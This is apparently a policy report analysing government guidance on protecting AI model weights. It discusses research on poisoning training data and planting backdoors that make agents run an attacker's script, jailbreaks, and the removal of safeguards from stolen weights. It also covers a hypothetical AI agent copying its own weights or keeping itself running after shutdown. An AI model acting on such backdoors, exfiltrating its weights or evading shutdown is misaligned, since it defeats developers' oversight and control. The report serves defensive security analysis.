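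The agencies also recommend secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without sharing their private data. Suppose a weight is 7. The developer splits it into two numbers that add up to 7, say 52 and −45, and gives one to each of two servers. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the first server calculates 156 and the second −135, and the sum is 21. If the developer chose the split at random, a thief who broke into one server would learn nothing about the weight. Real models also include steps that the servers cannot perform separately, so the servers have to keep exchanging data, which makes the method very slow for large models. The agencies warn that the amount of computation required may limit the use of such techniques.

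The 2025 advice on deletion is more specific about method than the 2024 guidance, but less strict about timing. The agencies recommend that, before reusing or retiring a drive, an organisation destroy the encryption key (cryptographic erasure), clear the drive's memory blocks or overwrite the data. In 2024, they recommended deleting leftover models as soon as the process that exposed them was finished. Under the newer advice, a forgotten checkpoint could stay on a working drive for years.

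None of the ten practices limits how many people can copy a file or how much data can leave the network, and none requires two people to approve access. An organisation that treated its weights as data and followed the sheet would encrypt and dispose of them more securely, but would gain much less protection from an insider.

### How an attacker can change weights without touching them

The sheet is more useful against an attacker who wants to change a model than against one who wants to copy it. At each step of training, the software adjusts the weights as follows:

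new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient measures how the error on the current training examples would change if each weight increased slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. An attacker who wrote some of the examples influences the gradient, and through it the weights.

The agencies say that somebody who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic of the system. An attacker can do this without entering the developer's network, by planting text that the developer then trains on. The access controls, two-person rule and hardware security module can all work perfectly without preventing this, and hashing or signing the finished file doesn't reveal it.

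The agencies cite *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), as evidence that outsiders can tamper with training data. Many earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker could do this and studied the consequences. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could actually insert malicious data, and described two ways to do it.

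The first is split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download the images. If a website's domain name has lapsed, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. In 2022 the researchers checked which domains in ten such datasets had expired and were for sale. They found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, or the larger COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M.

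The researchers then bought six expired domains from each dataset to see whether people still downloaded the images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead of an image. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. In 60% of trials, the model misclassified a chosen image as the researchers intended. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

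The second method, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from scheduled copies of a changing website. Wikipedia copies its articles twice a month, in a predictable order. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a false statement added just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. The researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when Wikipedia would copy an article, and about a third of corrections took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia.

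NSA and its partners repeat this number as the share that attackers "would be able to successfully poison", but Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, expected Wikipedia's user blocks and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They still considered the attack practical because much smaller amounts of poisoned data had been enough in earlier experiments.

Their remedy for split-view poisoning was to publish a hash of every image, so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Six of the datasets, including the English part of LAION-2B, later added hashes. The agencies also recommend hashes but still cite LAION-2B as a vulnerable dataset, which is fair only for people who download it without checking them. Rejecting every changed image can also mean losing most of a dataset. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but 1.8 million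 of them no longer matched the originals, although websites had probably just resized or recompressed many of them.

Hashes help even less with text from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. Such text makes up much of the training data for language models. The agencies suggest accepting information only if many websites carry it, and advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it. They admit that no one can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for foundation models.

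### How few documents are enough

When the agencies published the sheet, researchers usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to write more poisoned documents as the dataset grew. Five months later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage.

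The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the finished model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, and normal text otherwise. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250.

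The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, the share earlier researchers had assumed, would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, as long as these are few. Souly and colleagues' results undermine this advice. They poisoned their smallest and largest models with 250 documents each, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data. In a separate test, however, further training on clean data alone gradually weakened a backdoor, so it may matter whether the clean data come after the poison or are mixed in with it.

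Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

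The researchers tried two kinds of poison: invented conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command, and ordinary-looking technical documents that merely stated that the trigger called for this command. The documents worked far better, and they are harder to filter out because they look much less suspicious. The researchers also compared a rare string of characters with a more natural trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic". For this experiment, the table includes only results from the technical documents.

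| Experiment | Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 100 | 0.00006% | No working backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, file path | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | Malicious command on 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | Malicious command on 10.5% of prompts |
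| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Malicious command on 1.4% of prompts |

Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, which makes p about 8%. The true average chance per attempt could be higher, because some prompts may work much better than others. For an attacker who can wait for many users to run the agent, 8% may be enough.

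The 2,500-document result comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence of how few documents an attacker needs to produce a behaviour like this. The strong result took about half a million documents. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, though the attack became more effective as the models grew.

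This kind of poisoning could also lead to the theft of a frontier developer's weights. Suppose the developer uses its own model as a programming agent on machines that can read the weights. If a file path on one of them activates the backdoor, the agent runs the attacker's script with whatever access it has. The script could look for the weights and send them out. Hu and colleagues did not test this, but the measures they suggest would help, such as giving an agent as little access as possible and asking a person to confirm risky commands. The limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends would also help.

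The agencies' advice on monitoring also would not reveal a backdoor before the attack. They say slow changes in a system's performance probably indicate drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. A backdoored model shows neither kind of change until the trigger appears in its input. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

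### Assurances from model developers

Most of the sheet's readers cannot inspect the training data of the models they use, so the agencies suggest that they rely on the developer. According to the agencies, developers of foundation models need to be able to give assurances about their data and its sources, and to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. The agencies advise customers to be cautious with a model that lacks such assurances and to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate. Ideally, the developer would also describe its filters and provide test results showing that they work.

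The agencies address some of this to developers directly, saying that those who build foundation models must make every effort to filter out malicious data. But the advice is voluntary, so in practice a developer has to provide a certificate only if a customer insists on one and can buy elsewhere. The US Department of Defense might be able to insist, but a hospital with a standard subscription probably can't. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model often has no contract with the developer.

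The word "known" makes the certificate easier to give and less valuable. A developer can truthfully certify that it knows of no poisoned documents even if 250 are hidden among hundreds of millions. The customer would learn more from test results for the filters, but only about the kinds of poison the developer tested for. The agencies provide no standard form for the certificate and don't say who should check it.

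A certificate could still be useful in a contract. The developer would have to keep records of its sources, and the customer would have a remedy if the developer had concealed a known problem. A certificate could also help organisations that fine-tune somebody else's model, because a backdoor in the original may survive in their version.

The suggested assurances cover the data that went into the model, but not who can copy the weights or where the copies are. A developer could honestly give all of them even if one of its researchers kept the weights on a laptop. A customer worried about theft would have to write its own questions about access, encryption and the number of copies. It could take most of these questions from the 2024 sheet.

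## From June 2026: the Five Eyes statement on frontier AI and what followed

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page appeal to business leaders. They predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they warn that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They don't mention model weights or advise the companies that train these models on how to protect them.

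### Five actions for possible victims

The signatories lead the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres, CISA, and NSA's cyber security directorate. All six agencies had signed the 2024 deployment sheet, which has a separate heading on weights. The 2026 statement is written for the boards of organisations that might be attacked. The signatories say AI makes attacks easier and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They ask leaders to take five actions, which they describe as urgent rather than new. The last column of the table is this report's own application of each action to a frontier developer's weights, not the agencies'.

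| Action | What the agencies ask for | Possible use for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the attack surface | Limit unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that don't need them | Cut the weight store off from the internet |
| Patch faster | Install security updates sooner, especially on operational systems with long update cycles | Close known routes to the servers that hold weights |
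| Deal with legacy systems | Treat unsupported systems as strategic liabilities | Remove old machines that hold forgotten checkpoints |
| Strengthen access controls | Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions | Reduce the number of people who can copy the file |
| Prepare for incidents | Test response plans and assume that breaches will occur | Interrupt a transfer before it finishes |

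A frontier developer that did all this would be harder to steal from. But in their advice on incidents, the agencies assume that an organisation can contain a breach and recover, as a hospital can when it restores its records from a backup. A developer can't recover stolen weights that way. The agencies also call on "vendors", presumably including AI companies, to act, and they want products to be secure by design, but they don't explain what either request means for a model.

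The agency heads don't say exactly what they expect to happen within months. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* understands them to mean models that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reads the statement as a forecast that advanced hacking capabilities will be broadly available to the public within the year, though the statement doesn't say this. The difference matters because securing weights can keep a dangerous model from attackers while only a few companies have one, but achieves little once anyone can download an equivalent. CyberScoop also notes that the agencies don't specifically cite classified sources, so outsiders can't tell what evidence they had for the timeline.

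### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The statement came at a time of particular concern about Anthropic's models. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded one.

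In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, the administration acted on the advice of national security authorities, US intelligence agencies had early access to the models, and Anthropic employees were working with NSA. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, the public model, bypassing its safety measures. Scripps News reported that the company and the administration were meeting to try to resolve the matter when the Five Eyes statement appeared.

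An order of this kind restricts who may use a model. A developer can enforce it while queries pass through servers it controls, if it can establish its customers' nationality. The restriction also makes distillation from abroad harder, although proxy accounts can get around it. It does not stop an American customer from using the same jailbreak, and it has no effect on a thief who has the weights and so doesn't need an account. Conversely, a developer could secure its weights against theft by any state and still let every paying customer use the model to look for flaws.

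The order may even have made theft more attractive, since a foreign government that can no longer pay for access to a model has more reason to steal it. A government that restricts access because of the model's capabilities should therefore also ask how well the developer protects the weights.

### Would a stolen model arm the thief?

In 2024, the agencies emphasised the cost of producing a model when they argued for protecting weights. The June forecast could support a different argument, that anyone who steals a model able to find and exploit software flaws gains an offensive tool. This argument holds only if the capability lies in the weights, a thief can run them, the developer's safeguards can be removed, and no equally capable model is about to become public.

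Most of the capability is in the weights, but a model needs other software, often called scaffolding, to carry out an attack. Scaffolding passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A thief who took only the weights would have to write scaffolding or adapt a public version, and poor scaffolding could make the model much less effective. The thief would also need the architecture, but the names and dimensions of the tables in a weight file reveal much of it, and the code that runs the model is probably on the same servers.

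Protecting a model's weights would not be enough to keep its offensive capability from attackers, because the results of its work can be dangerous on their own. If a developer has used its model to find hundreds of unpatched flaws, a list of them may be worth more to a criminal than the model. The list would fit in an email, so a bandwidth limit designed to stop the theft of a terabyte would not stop it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* raises a similar concern about new code-breaking methods that AI companies discover.

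An amateur thief would struggle with the cost and engineering of running a stolen model, but an organised group probably would not, and a state could run many copies at once. A 1 TB model would need at least 13 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, and in practice perhaps two servers with eight apiece. At an assumed rental price of $3 per accelerator per hour, 16 would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. That is less than half of the $1 million budget that RAND attributes to the crime groups in its SL3 class. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would let the model fit on one server.

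Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the filters and account bans on the developer's servers, but the stolen model keeps its trained behaviour, such as refusing to write malware. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove this behaviour. Further training, merging or compression can weaken a model's safeguards without affecting its performance on tasks. A thief who compressed the file to get it out faster might therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

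The paper concerns published models, but anyone who has a model's weights can do the same things with them, however they obtained them. Help Net Security also reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a published 7-billion-parameter model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The experiment added a behaviour rather than removing a refusal, and a frontier model would need much more hardware. It still suggests that retraining a stolen model would cost little compared with training one from scratch.

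Jailbreaks weaken this part of the argument somewhat, because they let people misuse a model without stealing it. If a simple jailbreak worked on every request, a thief would gain less from having the weights. But a developer can fix a jailbreak and close the accounts that used it, and neither step affects a stolen copy.

The premise about other models is the least certain. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre told CNN, in remarks carried by Scripps News, that another company could produce the next highly capable model. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) mentions concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may soon catch up with American capabilities. If they do, or if an open-weight model reaches the same level, stealing the weights would only give the thief those capabilities sooner.

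A few months can still matter a great deal. Suppose a developer's new model finds 900 flaws in widely used software, the developer reports them privately, and software companies fix 100 a month. An open-weight model with the same ability appears after nine months, when all the flaws have been fixed. A thief who steals the closed model after one month can find the 800 remaining flaws, while one who steals it after six months can find 300. Many users install updates late, so in practice more flaws would be open to attack than these numbers suggest.

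In this example, the developer only has to keep the weights safe for nine months. Organisations need time to patch and to replace old systems, so the five actions in the June statement help more if attackers don't get the model in the meantime. That gives the agencies a good reason to discuss weight security and the five actions together.

The states most capable of stealing frontier weights may already have skilled hackers, and so gain less than a criminal group would from using the model in a single attack. But skilled hackers are scarce and take years to train, whereas a state with enough chips can run as many copies of a model as it likes. The argument for protecting weights because of a model's offensive capability therefore seems sound when the model is well ahead of anything public, and weakens as others catch up. It also implies that a developer should protect its newest model most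 strictly and can relax later, which the agencies' existing advice does not suggest.

### Who has made this argument

The House bill on an "AI Security Playbook" probably makes this point more clearly than any other government text. It named offensive hacking among the abilities that would make a stolen system a grave threat. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required stronger protection for the most capable systems bought by the military, but did not give hacking as the reason. Both texts come from legislators rather than the cyber agencies.

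In the June statement, the agency heads make only the first part of the argument, that frontier models will transform offensive capability. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, is more specific about the danger. It cites frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale as a reason for organisations to prepare.

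The US government has been more willing to discuss copying models without taking their weight files. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to "extract capabilities from American AI models". The September advisory on distillation from NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

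According to CyberScoop, the advisory presents distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy, which is an argument about competition. If distillation gives foreign developers similar capabilities, it also narrows the lead that makes model weights worth stealing.

A statement on cryptography addressed the danger of offensive AI more directly. On 2 December 2026, NSA, CISA and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy, said American AI companies had recently made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they expect such capabilities to be widely used, including by criminals and US adversaries, and want organisations to upgrade their systems before then.

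That approach makes sense if the capabilities will spread whatever the developers do. But theft could make them spread sooner, and CBS News, not the agencies, made the remark about stolen code-breaking methods. The statement on cryptography therefore resembles the June one, since in both the agencies ask possible victims to prepare for attackers with better models.

The agencies may have a practical reason not to argue that a model's hacking ability justifies strict protection of its weights. The same argument would seem to count against letting developers publish the weights of equally capable models, which would draw the agencies into the dispute over open-weight models. So far they have mostly given advice on using those models safely. Or they may treat advice for boards and advice for developers as separate jobs. Neither explanation appears in the documents.

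### The other joint publications

The agencies have published a good deal of other joint advice on AI since December 2025, but none of it appears to be devoted to weights.

The principles for AI in operational technology, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December, deal mainly with what a faulty or compromised AI system could do to the equipment around it. A supply-chain sheet followed in March 2026. It covers six components, including models, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The sheet is for organisations that develop, deploy or buy AI, and it treats each component as a possible source of vulnerabilities. For weights, this mostly extends the 2023 warning about imported models. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* also mentions model inversion, but as a risk to data.

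On 1 May 2026 CISA and agencies from all five countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* says the guidance covers the privileges, behaviour and accountability of AI agents, and recommends introducing them gradually under human oversight. Limiting an agent's privileges would protect weights on any machine where the agent works, whether or not the agencies intended this.

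The token guidance, released in October by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and partners in the other four countries, is mainly about controlling costs and keeping services running. It suggests that security teams monitor token use, because an unusual spike may indicate that somebody is taking data out. Such monitoring could reveal a crude attempt at distillation, but not the copying of a weight file, which uses no tokens. The agencies also suggest smaller or locally run models for simple tasks. An organisation that does this may become a deployer with its own weights to protect, and would then need the 2024 sheet.

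In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security and promised to work on interoperable standards and share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Model weights are not among the three priorities they announced, though a standard for AI security would almost certainly have to cover them.

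### October 2026: an AI agent as a possible copier

The most relevant publication of 2026 for frontier developers is a US document rather than a Five Eyes one. NIST, NSA and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October. *Key Practices* sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. This description fits frontier developers far better than the earlier documents' descriptions of their audiences, and it includes the research environments that the 2024 sheet neglected.

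NIST, NSA and CISA tell these organisations to find and restrict any "persistence mechanisms" an agent could use to keep operating after somebody has shut it down. They single out channels the AI system itself could use for "creating copies of SI model weights" and for running a model without monitoring. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues had already classed such a system as an insider threat, but earlier government guidance on weights had concentrated on human thieves.

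An agent cannot read its own weights just because it runs on them. A typical agent works like this:

1. A server that holds the weights produces text, which may include a command.
2. The scaffolding runs the command on a separate computer, called a sandbox, that is supposed to be isolated.
3. The scaffolding returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next command.

To copy the weights, the agent must run a command on a machine that can read the file, then find somewhere to send it. It faces many of the same obstacles as a human intruder. If the sandbox has no connection to the weight store, the agent must first find a flaw or an exposed password. NIST, NSA and CISA expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so they do not treat the sandbox as sufficient protection.

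Copying is the more serious danger because the developer cannot control a copy running elsewhere or stop it by shutting down the original. An agent could also get some of the same benefit without moving the file, by finding an internal model server whose queries nobody checks and using the model there unnoticed. This is presumably why the agencies name the two channels together.

Most of their remedies are familiar. Developers should give agents only the access a task requires, use infrastructure once then discard it, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, where possible only to approved addresses. The access rule should usually be easy to follow for an agent that writsoftware, which rarely needs to read a frontier model's weights, but it is harder to follow for an agent that trains models. A developer could let such an agent start a training job and see test scores while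 another program handles the weights.

A list of approved addresses, like the one OpenAI uses in its research environment, doesn't limit how much data can be sent to those addresses. An agent allowed to download software from a public code site could upload the weights to that site. A gateway could block this by allowing only downloads, or by stopping any session that sends out more than a few megabytes. The agencies don't recommend either measure by name, and their technical controls include no limit on the volume of outgoing data or the number of copies of the weights.

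The agencies' definition of an "SI control incident" separates cases that could look identical in the network logs. If an agent sends a weight file to an outside server without any instruction, the event is a control incident. If an intruder had hidden the instruction in a web page the agent read, or had planted a backdoor in the model, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction helps investigators establish what went wrong, but an organisation can't wait for their findings before it cuts the connection. The controls on copying are useful in both cases.

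National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that after an incident, developers should preserve weights and intermediate checkpoints as far as an investigation requires. This conflicts somewhat with the 2024 advice to delete leftover models promptly. Each checkpoint kept as evidence is another usable copy of the model, and some may contain the behaviour that caused the incident. Encrypting each checkpoint with a separate key would help, as it does with old backups, and investigators could query the checkpoints without downloading them.

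Before restarting, the developer should rebuild from verified weights and software. Hashes help verify the stored files, but they can't show whether the model had already learned the unwanted behaviour. If an incident happens at step 10,400 of a training run and the last checkpoint is from step 10,000, the developer still has to test that checkpoint and may have to go back to an earlier one. The agencies also say that recovery during training should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later.

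All five countries had published guidance in May, so National Law Review is wrong to call the practices the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agentic AI. Its lawyers also expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which is more plausible. If a court or regulator uses them that way, a developer whose agent copied its weights would have to explain why the channel was open, but one whose employee copied the same file could point out that the practices concern agents.
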